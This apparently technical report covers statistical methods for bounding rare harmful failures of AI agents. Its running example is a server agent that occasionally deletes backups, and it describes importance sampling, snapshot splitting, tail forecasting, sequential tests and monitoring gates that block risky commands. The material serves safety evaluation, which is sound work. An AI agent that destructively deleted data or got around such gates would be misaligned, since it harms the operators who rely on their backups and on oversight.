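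The cheapest cap can miss rare failures that happen late in an episode. In the pilot above, only two of the ten episodes that had not succeeded by the medium cap succeeded later. But an agent that has already tried the safe options may be more likely to delete a backup than one that finishes early. The test should therefore use the same cap as the deployed agent, even if the last few million tokens rarely produce a success.

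Testers would like to predict the results of long runs from shorter ones. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens. The full evaluation takes five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve. A rare failure that appears only late in an episode would probably be at least as hard to predict.

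### Dividing $100,000

Suppose a developer has $100,000 to test the server agent at its deployed length of 100 calls. One week of set-up costs $4,800. A pilot of 60 episodes with a high token cap costs about $600, at $10 each. It shows how long the agent needs and how much the expensive episodes cost. The developer keeps $4,600 in reserve in case the average episode costs more than $6, and spends the remaining $90,000 on tasks at $500 each and episodes at $6 each.

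If every episode is clean, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate depends on the split and on what the claim covers:

| Tasks × episodes per task | Bound for the tested tasks | Bound for all tasks, if the agent fails half the time on vulnerable ones | Bound for all tasks, with no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 14,916 | 0.02% | 48% | 95% |
| 50 × 216 | 0.03% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| 162 × 9 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
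| 177 × 1 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

For a claim about all server tasks, running nine episodes on each of 162 tasks is a good choice. It gives nearly the same bound as running one episode on each of 177 tasks if the developer makes no assumption about repeats, and a much better bound if the agent fails only half the time on vulnerable tasks. Even so, the bound is close to 1%, because writing the tasks takes $81,000 of the $90,000 budget.

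Cheaper tasks would help far more than any change in the number of repeats. Suppose an engineer spends $20,000 on a program that generates servers with different disk layouts, file names and requests, and checking each generated task costs $4. The other $70,000 then pays for 7,000 different tasks, each run once. If none of the runs fails, the overall failure rate is below about 1 in 2,300. This limit applies only to the kinds of server the program can generate, so the engineer should base the program on a sample of real servers.

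If 5% of the generated tasks are risky, a proportional split gives them 350 episodes, enough to put an upper bound of 0.9% on their failure rate. Moving 1,000 episodes from ordinary to risky tasks would lower that bound to 0.2%, while the bound on the overall rate would weaken only from 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 2,000.

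## Can rare failures be sampled more efficiently than by plain repetition?

Testing an agent that deletes backups once in 10,000 episodes costs roughly $61,000 per observed failure. Stratified allocation helps a tester who knows which tasks are risky, but most episodes of those tasks still won't contain a failure. Analysts in finance and manufacturing reduce this cost by making rare events happen more often and then correcting for the change. Researchers have begun to apply the same methods to language models, with large savings on short outputs. The methods are harder to apply to agents because an agent episode is much longer and changes the state of a machine.

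### Importance sampling

In *importance sampling*, the tester runs an altered version of the agent that fails more often, then gives each failure less weight. Let P(x) be the probability that the original agent produces episode x, and Q(x) the probability that the altered one does. Let h(x) be 1 if the episode contains a failure and 0 otherwise. The original agent's failure rate is the total probability of all its failing episodes:

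p = Σ P(x)·h(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) doesn't change the sum:

p = Σ Q(x)·[P(x) ÷ Q(x)]·h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over episodes of the altered agent. The tester can therefore run n of those episodes and estimate the original failure rate as

estimate = (1/n)·Σ w(xᵢ)·h(xᵢ), where w(x) = P(x) ÷ Q(x)

Suppose the altered server agent deletes a backup in half of its episodes, and every kind of deletion is 5,000 times as likely as with the original agent. Each failure then has a weight of 1/5,000. In 100 episodes the tester can expect 50 failures, so the estimated failure rate for the original agent is 50 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 100, or 1 in 10,000, with a relative standard error of 10%. Plain repetition would need about a million episodes for the same precision.

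The estimate is right on average for any altered agent that can produce every failure the original can. Its precision depends on how evenly the alteration raises the probability of different failures. If r is the altered agent's failure rate and D measures the unevenness (D is zero in the example), then

relative variance = (1 − r + D) ÷ (n·r)

The best possible altered agent would fail every time, with each kind of failure occurring in the same proportion as among the original agent's failures. The estimate would have zero variance, so a single episode would give the exact failure rate. But building that agent requires already knowing that rate, so testers have to use an approximation.

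### Savings on short outputs

Angell and colleagues tried this with their five small open models and 313 harmful requests. For each model, they made an altered copy that refused less often, and tuned the strength of the alteration on a tenth of the requests. They drew 1,000 answers per request from the altered copy and compared the reweighted results with 10,000 answers per request from the original model. The estimates generally agreed, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, while 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

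The comparison is weakest for the rarest answers. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, a reference set of 10,000 answers from plain sampling contains one harmful answer on average, which is too few for a precise check. The comparison also excludes requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answers, which are where a tester would most need the method.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained altered copies of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 (about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters) to produce a chosen event more often while staying close to the original model. They chose events whose true probabilities they could measure accurately, mostly the appearance of a particular token in a short text. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, the method needed about 1,100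 samples to come within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. Including training the altered copy, the method used about 950 times less compute than plain sampling.

Training makes the method uneconomical for more common events. The researchers also tested events in which three given words had to appear in a fixed order:

| Probability of the event | Plain samples | Samples from the altered copy | Plain cost ÷ cost with training |
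|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

When the words could appear in any order, the largest cost advantage fell to a factor of 11, partly because the altered copy had to cover more ways of producing the event. Similarly, an agent can delete a backup in many ways. Each altered copy took 38,400 outputs to train. If training an altered server agent took that many episodes, running and grading them would cost about $233,000, more than the $180,000 that plain repetition costs to support a claim of 1 in 10,000.

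Both methods need access to the model's weights, and Yang and colleagues' method also requires training a copy of the model. A developer can use them on its own model, and anyone can use them on an open one, but an outside tester can't use them on a closed model.

The technique that Yang and colleagues used to measure the true probabilities may also be useful. For each ordinary output, they added up the probabilities the model assigned to the target token at each step until the token appeared. Outputs in which it never appeared therefore still contributed to the estimate, and the relative standard error was below 1% for GPT-2 Small's rarest 50-token events. A tester with access to token probabilities could replay clean server episodes and add up the probability of a particular deletion command at each call. The sum would cover only the commands the tester chose, so it would probably understate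 the failure rate.

### Why the savings may not carry over to agents

The weight of an episode is a product of ratios, one for every token the model writes:

w = [P(token 1) ÷ Q(token 1)] × [P(token 2) ÷ Q(token 2)] × …

Tool output doesn't affect the weight, because the server responds to a command the same way whichever model wrote it. But the server agent writes 50,000 tokens, and small differences between the two models accumulate. The *divergence* between them is the average of ln(P ÷ Q) over the original model's outputs, measured in *nats*. A divergence of 0.001 nats per token is about the same as between a fair coin and one that lands heads 52% of the time, but over 50,000 tokens it adds up to 50 nats.

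The number of samples needed grows roughly as the exponential of the divergence. Yang and colleagues use an *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the weighted ones. As a share of the total, it can be no larger than e^(−D), where D is the divergence in nats. At 0.001 nats per token, the cost of an alteration depends on how many of the agent's commands the altered model writes:

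| Commands from the altered model | Tokens | Divergence | Samples per effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.5 nats | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 5 nats | about 150 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 10 nats | about 22,000 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 50 nats | about 5 × 10²¹ |

These figures assume that the alteration affects all of the agent's text, including file listings and explanations unrelated to backups. An alteration that made only harmful commands more likely would give much more precise estimates, since uneven weights reduce precision only if they belong to failing episodes. Angell and colleagues limit the problem by using the altered copy to write the start of an answer and the original model to write the rest, so all the ratios after the switch are exactly 1. A tester could likewise use the altered model for a single command, but would have to know at which call a failure is likely to begin.

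Yang and colleagues found that the savings remained large as outputs grew from 10 to 50 tokens, so the method doesn't necessarily fail on longer text. Their training penalizes departures from the original model, which limits the total divergence. But an episode of the server task is a thousand times longer than their longest outputs, so the divergence per token would have to be about a thousand times smaller to keep the total the same. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns but leave testing it to future work.

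Closed models are another obstacle, because the provider may not reveal the probability of each token. The calculation also needs the token probabilities for any private reasoning, which the provider may hide altogether.

Importance sampling can also underestimate the failure rate without warning. Suppose half of the server agent's failures come from deletion commands and half from a synchronization tool that overwrites old backups. The altered agent deletes backups in half of its episodes, but it uses the synchronization tool only a tenth as often as the original. In 1,000 episodes, there is a 99.5% chance that it never overwrites a backup, in which case the estimate will be about half the true rate. Otherwise, a single overwritten backup, with a weight of 10, raises the estimate to about 1%, about 100 times the true rate. These errors cancel over many tests, but a developer normally runs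 only one. Yang and colleagues warn that the effective sample size calculated from observed failures can't reveal the problem, because those failures don't include the missing kind.

A tester may also learn little about one task from an accurate estimate for another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests, 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. One rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4, one of the five models, from less than one in a million to 19%. Importance sampling can reduce the number of repeats per task, but supporting a claim about all tasks still requires testing many different ones.

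### Splitting episodes from snapshots

*Splitting* leaves the agent unaltered. The tester saves a snapshot of the sandbox and conversation whenever an episode moves closer to failure, then runs many continuations from that point. For a failure with three stages before it, the failure rate is the product

p = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × P(stage 3 | stage 2) × P(failure | stage 3)

On the server, the agent might open the backup directory, list a backup as a file it could remove, write a deletion script that includes that backup, and then run the script. Suppose each step has a probability of 0.1 once the previous one has happened. The tester runs 1,000 episodes from the beginning, and the agent opens the backup directory in about 100 of them. The tester then starts 1,000 continuations from snapshots taken at that point in those 100 episodes. In about 100 of the continuations, the agent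 lists a backup for removal, and the tester repeats the process for the remaining steps.

The relative variance of each measured probability is 0.9 ÷ (1,000 × 0.1), or 0.009. The four variances add up to 0.036, which gives a relative standard error of about 19%. Plain repetition would need about 278,000 full episodes to match that error and would cost $1.7 million. Even if every continuation cost as much as a full episode, splitting would cost about $24,000.

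Continuations usually cost less than full episodes, but the saving is smaller than the share of calls they skip. Starting after the fiftieth of 100 calls saves only 35% of the token cost, because later calls contain more history. If the cache has expired by then, reloading the history adds about 30 cents.

The advantage grows as failures become rarer. For a rate of 1 in a million, the tester would need six steps of probability 0.1 instead of four. With 1,000 continuations at each step, the relative error would be about 23%. Plain repetition would need about 18.5 million episodes to reach the same error.

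Splitting depends on a valid measure of progress towards failure. Yang and colleagues explain why there is often no such measure for agents. Whether an agent has deleted important data is well defined, but there is no natural score for how close it came to doing so. The ideal score would be the probability that the episode will end in failure from its current state, but calculating that probability is the problem splitting was meant to solve. Training a model to predict it would require examples of failures, which are rare. A tester would have to use their understanding of the task to choose the stages, or ask a judge model to rate each step.

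Some failures may skip the stages. For example, the server agent could delete the backups with one overly broad command, without opening their directory. If half of all failures happen this way, there is a 95% chance that none of the first 1,000 episodes contains such a failure, in which case splitting will again give about half the true rate.

The sandbox also has to be restorable. A snapshot must include the files, running programs and conversation, and each continuation needs its own copy with fresh random draws. This is feasible for a server without internet access. An agent that sends emails or changes records on an outside service is harder to test, because restoring the sandbox doesn't undo those actions.

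Continuations from the same snapshot may also have similar outcomes. In the example, each of the 100 snapshots produces ten continuations. If outcomes from the same snapshot have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 at each of the last three steps, and the relative error rises from 19% to about 40%. The 4,000 runs would still give an estimate as precise as about 63,000 plain episodes would. The error could be larger, since many of the later snapshots may descend from a few early ones. Repeating the whole procedure several times would show how much the estimates vary.

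### Staged sampling of single responses

Two 2026 papers apply the same product of probabilities to language models, but to single responses instead of agent episodes. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often random prompts cause a model to write extremely long or repetitive responses. For length, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 100 with the longest responses. They then made small changes to those prompts, accepting a change only if the response stayed above the length threshold, and repeated this with a higher threshold.

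With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the response-length threshold rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118, then 20,000. After 3,700 evaluations, the estimated rate of responses of at least 20,000 tokens was about 1 in 3,000 prompts. Plain sampling of 3,700 prompts would have produced about one such response. If the prompts at each stage had been independent, matching the method's precision would have taken about 100,000 plain samples. The prompts were variations on one another, so the real reduction in samples was probably smaller.

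The method needs only prompts and responses, so it can be used on closed models. In four settings that the researchers also sampled directly, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those checks covered. They also caution that the results don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment, because the prompts are artificial. Using a different model's vocabulary to generate the prompts changed some estimates by up to a hundredfold. Response length also provides a ready-made measure of progress, but a failure such as deleting a backup has none.

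*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, in small models of one, two and four layers. The method applies the stages of multilevel splitting to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Idealized multilevel splitting is unbiased, but this version samples activations from a fitted distribution, so its estimates can be wrong where that distribution differs from the real one. Like the methods that alter a model, it needs access to the model's internals.

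For the rarest tokens, importance-sampling methods that searched over inputs often found none that produced the token, and so estimated its probability as zero. A zero estimate may therefore mean only that the search failed. Parulekar and Liu also compared their method with one that tended to overestimate rare probabilities, and suggest that overestimates might be preferable in a cautious audit of catastrophic risks.

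### Forecasting from the largest risks

An agent may fail on one task once in 50 attempts and on another once in a million. A tester who knew these probabilities could tell which task was likely to fail first. *Tail extrapolation* uses the largest failure probabilities in a small sample of tasks to forecast the largest in a bigger sample.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behavior its *elicitation probability*. They convert each elicitation probability q into a score that rises with q:

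ψ = −ln(−ln q)

They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = a·ψ + b

To forecast the worst of n queries, they extend the line to the score that 1 in n queries should exceed. The line implies that −ln q for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 server tasks fails 1 time in 10,000, and the worst of 1,000 fails 1 time in 1,000. Then −ln q falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor for each further tenfold increase predicts a failure probability of about 0.6% for the worst of 10,000 tasks and 2% for the worst of 100,000.

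The straight line depends on an assumption about the shape of the tail. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the logarithm of the share of values above a given score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. The forecast could be far off if the tail has another shape or if the sample is too small to reach the straight part.

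The Gumbel method was tested on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. Fitting a log-normal distribution to all the queries gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous for a developer than overestimating it.

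These forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, and the new queries came from the same source as the old ones. If the agent always fails on one kind of server that appears in 1 in 5,000 tasks, a sample of 1,000 tasks has an 82% chance of containing no such tasks, and the ten highest scores would then show no sign of the failure.

Measuring the elicitation probabilities for agents would be expensive. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated them from the model's token probabilities for one fixed answer, which requires no sampling. When they had to sample, they drew 100 responses per query, or 500 if too few queries had produced the behavior. Running 100 episodes on each of 1,000 server tasks would cost about $608,000, and would usually produce no failures on tasks where the agent fails much less than 1% of the time.

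For short answers, importance sampling can estimate the probabilities with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues estimated them for 30% of about 7,700 reworded requests and used the results to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were reliable, but the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first, so this was a mild test of extrapolation.

### Which methods give a bound

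Tail extrapolation gives only an estimate. Jones and colleagues attach no uncertainty range to their forecasts and list adding one as future work.

Importance sampling gives only an estimate of the failure rate, not an upper bound, unless the weights have a known maximum. The tester can set a maximum by randomly choosing the original or altered agent before each episode. If each has an even chance, no weight can exceed 2, and n episodes without a failure give an upper bound of about 6/n, twice the 3/n from plain repetition. Angell and colleagues mix the original and altered models at every token. An equal mix would limit each token's weight to 2, but an episode's weight is the product of its tokens' weights, so the limit for an episode of 50,000 tokens would be 2^50,000, which is too large to be useful.

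Splitting can give a strong bound if its conditions hold. Suppose that in the server test 100 of 1,000 runs succeed at each of the first three steps, and none of the 1,000 continuations at the last step ends in failure. If the upper limit for each step has a 1.25% chance of being wrong, the chance that any of the four is wrong is at most 5%. The limits are then about 12.4% for each of the first three steps and 0.44% for the last, and multiplying them gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 120,000. Plain repetition would give a bound of only 1 in 1,300 from 4,000 episodes without a failure.

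The stronger figure requires that continuations are independent and that every failure passes through all the stages. Seeing no failures can't confirm either condition. Without both conditions, the tester can rely only on the 1,000 episodes that started from a fresh server. If those all run to the end without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 330.

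## Can testing stop early, or use cheaper substitutes for full episodes?

Suppose a tester plans 2,995 server episodes and allows no failures, but the agent deletes a backup in the 40th. The test can no longer support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, so the tester can stop and save most of the $18,000. Under this rule, testing an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 950 episodes on average. Stopping after a failure never helps a bad agent pass, so it is safer than stopping early because the results look good.

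### Why repeated checks break a bound

A tester might recalculate the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after every episode and stop as soon as it falls below 1 in 1,000. An agent whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 then has several chances to pass, first after 2,995 episodes with no failures, then after about 4,740 with one, and so on. The second chance raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%, and allowing up to five failures raises it to 12.8%. With an unlimited budget, the agent would be certain to pass eventually, because at some point its failure count would be low enough by chance.

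### Wald's sequential test

The *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, lets a tester check the results after every episode. The tester first sets an acceptable failure rate, here 1 in 10,000, and an unacceptable one, here 1 in 1,000, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. After each episode, the tester calculates how many times more probable the results are at the acceptable rate than at the unacceptable one. The agent passes when this ratio reaches 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19, and fails when it drops to 1/19.

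In logarithms, each clean episode adds ln(0.9999 ÷ 0.999), or 0.0009005, and each failure subtracts ln(10), or 2.303. A pass takes a total of ln(19), or 2.944. Dividing by 0.0009005 gives

episodes needed to pass ≈ 3,270 + 2,560 × number of failures

The agent fails the test if its second failure comes within roughly the first 1,850 episodes, or its third within the first 4,400. A single failure is never enough to reject it.

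The table compares Wald's test with fixed plans that stop as soon as their result is certain. All four have about a 5% chance of passing an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Plan | Chance that a 1-in-10,000 agent passes | Average episodes for that agent | Average episodes for a 1-in-1,000 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 episodes, no failures | 74% | 2,590 | 950 |
| 4,740 episodes, up to one failure | 92% | 4,600 | 1,940 |
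| 6,300 episodes, up to two failures | 97% | 6,250 | 2,930 |
| Wald's test | 98% | 4,160 | 2,480 |

Wald's test passes the good agent about as often as the plan that allows two failures does, but it uses a third fewer episodes, which saves about $13,000. It needs more episodes when an agent's failure rate lies between the two rates the test compares. For an agent that fails once in 2,600 episodes, the test takes about 5,300 episodes on average and could take far more, so the tester needs to budget for extra episodes.

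*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses Wald's test to check whether a change has lowered an agent's ordinary pass rate, and reports needing 78% fewer trials than a fixed plan. A test for rare failures can't save that much on an agent with a clean record. An agent that fails once in 1,000 episodes has more than a 5% chance of completing any number below 2,995 without a failure, so a stopping rule that limits the chance of passing such an agent to 5% can't pass an agent sooner.

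Running episodes in parallel reduces the savings from stopping early. With 1,000 sandboxes, up to 1,000 episodes may still be running when the test reaches its decision, and together they cost about $6,000. The tester should also count episodes in the order they started, because if episodes with failures take longer than clean ones, the first episodes to finish will make the agent look safer than it is.

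### Bounds that stay valid at every look

Wald's test gives a decision but no interval for the failure rate. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each episode, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. The tester can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and report the latest interval. *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) uses a one-sided version, the kind needed for a claim about a maximum failure rate.

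Some confidence sequences are far too wide for rare failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple formula in which the interval extends on either side of the observed rate by

√[ln(2·log₂(2n) ÷ 0.05) ÷ 2n]

With this formula, a tester would need about 3.4 million episodes without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The number is so large because the formula also has to work for failure rates near 50%, where the observed rate varies much more by chance.

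Building the sequence from likelihood ratios is better. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does this to get a counterpart of the exact interval for a fixed number of trials. The number of episodes needed then depends on how the tester weights the alternative failure rates that are compared with 1 in 1,000. Giving equal weight to every possible rate takes about 12,400 clean episodes. Putting all the weight on 1 in 10,000 takes about 3,330, only 11% more than the fixed plan. The tester has to choose these weights before the test.

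### Ending an episode early

The scaffold can end an episode once the server agent has deleted a backup, because nothing the agent does later can change the grade. This saves little when failures are rare. An agent that fails once in 1,000 episodes will fail about three times in 2,995, on average. Ending those three episodes at the fiftieth call would save about $10.

Ending clean episodes early would save much more, but it is safe only when failure has become impossible. If the agent gives up its administrator rights at the 60th call and can't regain them, stopping there cuts the token cost from $4.94 to $2.26. In most episodes, failure remains possible until the end, since the agent could delete a backup with its last command.

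Cheng and colleagues prove a limit on what early ending can save in the worst case. Suppose a tester plans N runs of up to K steps each, and the budget covers B steps in total. The budget pays for at most m = B/K complete runs, rounded down and capped at N. However the tester decides which runs to continue, the worst-case mean squared error of the estimated rate is at least

(N − m)(N + 2) ÷ [6N²(m + 2)]

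In the proof, every decisive event happens at the last step, so only complete runs reveal it. A budget of 100,000 calls can complete only 1,000 of 10,000 planned 100-call episodes, so m is 1,000 and the worst-case error is at least 1.2 percentage points. That worst case includes failure rates near 50%, so the figure overstates the error for a rare failure, but the argument about incomplete runs holds at any failure rate.

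A tester can instead end apparently safe episodes at random and give more weight to the ones that continue. Suppose that in 90% of 10,000 server episodes, the agent hasn't touched the backup directory by the fiftieth call. The tester continues one in five of these and counts any failure in them five times. The token bill falls from $49,400 to about $26,400. But if no episode fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is only about 1 in 670, because 1,800 complete episodes have to represent 90% of real use. Spending the same $26,400 on complete episodes would give a tighter bound of about 1 in 1,800. Ending episodes at random can still help estimate a failure rate if the early signs are reliable.

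### Starting from prepared states

Testers can also skip the beginning of a task. In some tests for dangerous abilities, they divide the task into milestones and start the agent at each one from a prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate what a tester can claim if the agent never passes any milestone. If every failed attempt sends the agent back to the start, its chance of completing k milestones within B attempts is at most

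(B − k + 1) × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

where each p is the chance of passing one milestone and each attempt covers one milestone. Because the probabilities multiply, a few short runs can support a strong claim. With four milestones and ten unsuccessful attempts at each, a tester can be 97.5% confident that the chance of completing the task is at most 1 in 100 over 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt, the same record supports the claim for only 10 attempts.

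This method suits tasks that the agent can hardly do. The server agent would often pass early milestones, such as opening the backup directory, so the record would not be clean. The tester could skip testing those milestones and assume the agent always passes them, but the bound would then depend entirely on the remaining ones.

The bound also assumes that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. The test can't check this. Suppose the agent passes every milestone when a hidden condition is present, which is 1% of the time, and none otherwise. From a fresh start, it passes each of two milestones 1% of the time. Multiplying those rates gives 1 in 10,000, but the agent actually passes both in 1 of every 100 episodes.

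### Smaller task sets

Benchmark designers save money by dropping tasks. Hugging Face describes a 100- to 200-fold reduction in the computing needed for HELM, a large set of language-model tests, that barely changed how models ranked. Another project cut MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. For agent benchmarks, the best reduction Hugging Face reports is 2- to 3.5-fold.

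That reduction comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, in which Franck Ndzomga keeps only tasks that earlier agents solved 30% to 70% of the time. Tasks that all agents solve or all agents fail don't help distinguish good agents from bad ones. Under a standard model of test questions, the information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success, so it is largest when p is 50%. The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks and largely preserved the agents' rankings.

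Predicting each agent's score on the full benchmark was harder. Even with the best selection method for each benchmark, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in scores when the researcher held out one agent at a time, but only 65% when the agents used a new scaffold. Ndzomga advises against using the filter for absolute claims about an agent.

A claim about a rare failure depends on the failure rate itself, not just on how agents rank. If dropping tasks made every agent's measured failure rate ten times too low, the ranking would be unchanged, but every claimed rate would be wrong. The filter also removes the tasks that nearly every agent completes, which may be the ones where the rare failures happen. Suppose 60% of server tasks are easy, and the agent deletes a backup in 1 in 500 of them but never in the harder ones. Its true failure rate is 1.2 in 1,000, but a test without the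 easy tasks would measure zero. Filtering by failure rate instead of success rate would leave no tasks, because agents don't delete backups 30% of the time on any ordinary server task.

If the tester runs each task once, even a representative subset gives a weaker bound on the failure rate. Cutting 2,995 tasks to 1,000 raises the upper bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 330. Other agents' results can help predict a new agent's score on the missing tasks, but they can't show that this agent never deletes a backup on those tasks.

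### Cheap runs as a correction

A tester can combine a few full episodes with many cheap ones, in which a smaller model replaces the agent or a program imitates the tools. Suppose the cheap agent fails more often on the tasks in the full test than it does in a much larger sample. Those tasks were probably riskier than average, so the tester should lower the full agent's estimated failure rate. This correction is called a *control variate*:

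estimate = Y − β·(C − γ)

Y and C are the failure rates of the full and cheap agents on the shared tasks, γ is the cheap agent's failure rate in the larger sample, and β sets the size of the correction. With the best β and a very large sample from the cheap agent, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between the two agents' outcomes. A correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variance, so the tester needs 36% as many full episodes for the same precision.

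*Prediction-powered inference* applies the same idea to a model's predictions of the outcome. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that when the outcome and the prediction are both yes or no, no other unbiased method using these predictions has lower variance in large samples.

The cheap runs also cost money. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (Iyanda and Arief, 2026) derives the best split between cheap and full runs. At a correlation of 0.8, the saving would be 64% if cheap runs were free. If a cheap run costs a tenth as much as a full one, the best split is about four cheap runs for each full one, and the saving falls to 27%. If a cheap run costs a hundredth as much, the saving is 54%.

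For rare failures, a high correlation is difficult to achieve. Iyanda and Arief show that as failures become rarer, the remaining share of the variance approaches

1 − recall × precision

*Recall* is the share of the full agent's failures that the cheap run predicts, and *precision* is the share of predicted failures that really happen. A correlation of 0.8 requires, for example, 80% for both. Suppose the cheap run predicts 80% of failures but also gives a false alarm in 1% of clean episodes:

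| Full agent's failure rate | Variance removed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 69% |
| 1 in 100 | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% |

As failures become rarer, false alarms increasingly outnumber them, and the predictions become less informative about the real failures. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, notes a similar limit. Without an adjustable β, the predictions help only if their error rate is below 25% for an outcome with a 50% probability, and below about 9.5% for one with a 10% probability.

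Random variation in the agent's behavior also limits how many full episodes a prediction can save. A prediction based only on the task can remove only the variance that comes from differences between tasks. If the server agent fails once in 20 episodes on vulnerable tasks and never on others, that is about 5% of the total variance, so even a perfect prediction of each task's risk would save only about 5% of the full episodes. Using a single extra run of the same agent as the predictor would remove only about 0.25% of the variance.

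Iyanda and Arief tested control variates on a simulated power grid, using a program that predicted overloads from weather and demand forecasts. When they trained the program on 10,000 ordinary days, it removed 34% of the variance for overloads with a 1 in 1,000 probability, 5% for those at 1 in 10,000, and none for rarer ones. Training it on days with extreme heat and demand raised the reduction to 60% or more at every rate. An agent tester could similarly train a predictor on adversarial tasks, provided the same warning signs appear in ordinary tasks.

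The tester also needs failures to measure the correlation. Iyanda and Arief recommend observing at least about 20 failures, because with only about two the correction can increase the variance. Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with a standard error of 25% takes 16,000 full episodes, or 5,760 with cheap runs at a correlation of 0.8. Those 5,760 episodes would contain only about six failures. If they contained none, the estimated β would be zero, and the cheap runs would not strengthen the bound at all.

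Testers can combine predictions with early stopping. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses predictions from past models' results to choose questions, and its intervals remain valid even if those predictions are poor. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) builds one confidence sequence for the cheap scores and another for their errors, then adds the two. Its simplest version assumes the variance of an even coin flip, so its intervals would be much too wide for rare failures.

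### Reusing old records

Grading an existing server record costs about $1.03, including human review, compared with $6.08 for a new episode. If 2,995 suitable records already exist, a tester can check them against a new failure rule for about $3,100, instead of running as many new episodes for about $18,000.

The records must come from the same version of the agent, in the same scaffold, on tasks where the failure was possible. They must include every command, and their owner must not have withheld records of failures. Few collections meet these conditions. Hugging Face reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had grown to 26,597 episodes by April 2026, but those episodes are spread across many agents. The EvalEval Coalition's shared format, Every Eval Ever, could make pooling easier because it comes with programs that convert records from several common testing tools.

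Records of real use can also count as episodes. A company that runs the server agent 200 times a day collects 2,995 records in 15 days, all on the tasks the company cares about. If operators stop the agent whenever it approaches the backups, the records measure its failure rate under supervision, which may be much lower than its rate without supervision. The records also provide little evidence about its failure rate on other companies' servers. Because the company's customers bear the risk while it collects the records, this approach can tighten a bound after release but can't replace testing beforehand.

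### Carrying evidence over to a changed agent

A change to the agent normally resets the count of clean episodes to zero. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, identify changes for which old records remain useful. They study agents with a *gate*, which blocks any command that a monitoring model scores as too risky. To assess a stricter gate, they replay each old episode up to the first command that the new gate would block. If it would block nothing, the old outcome still holds. If the gate would have ended the episode there, only harm before that command counts. But if the gate would have let the agent try again, the record doesn't show what the agent would have done next.

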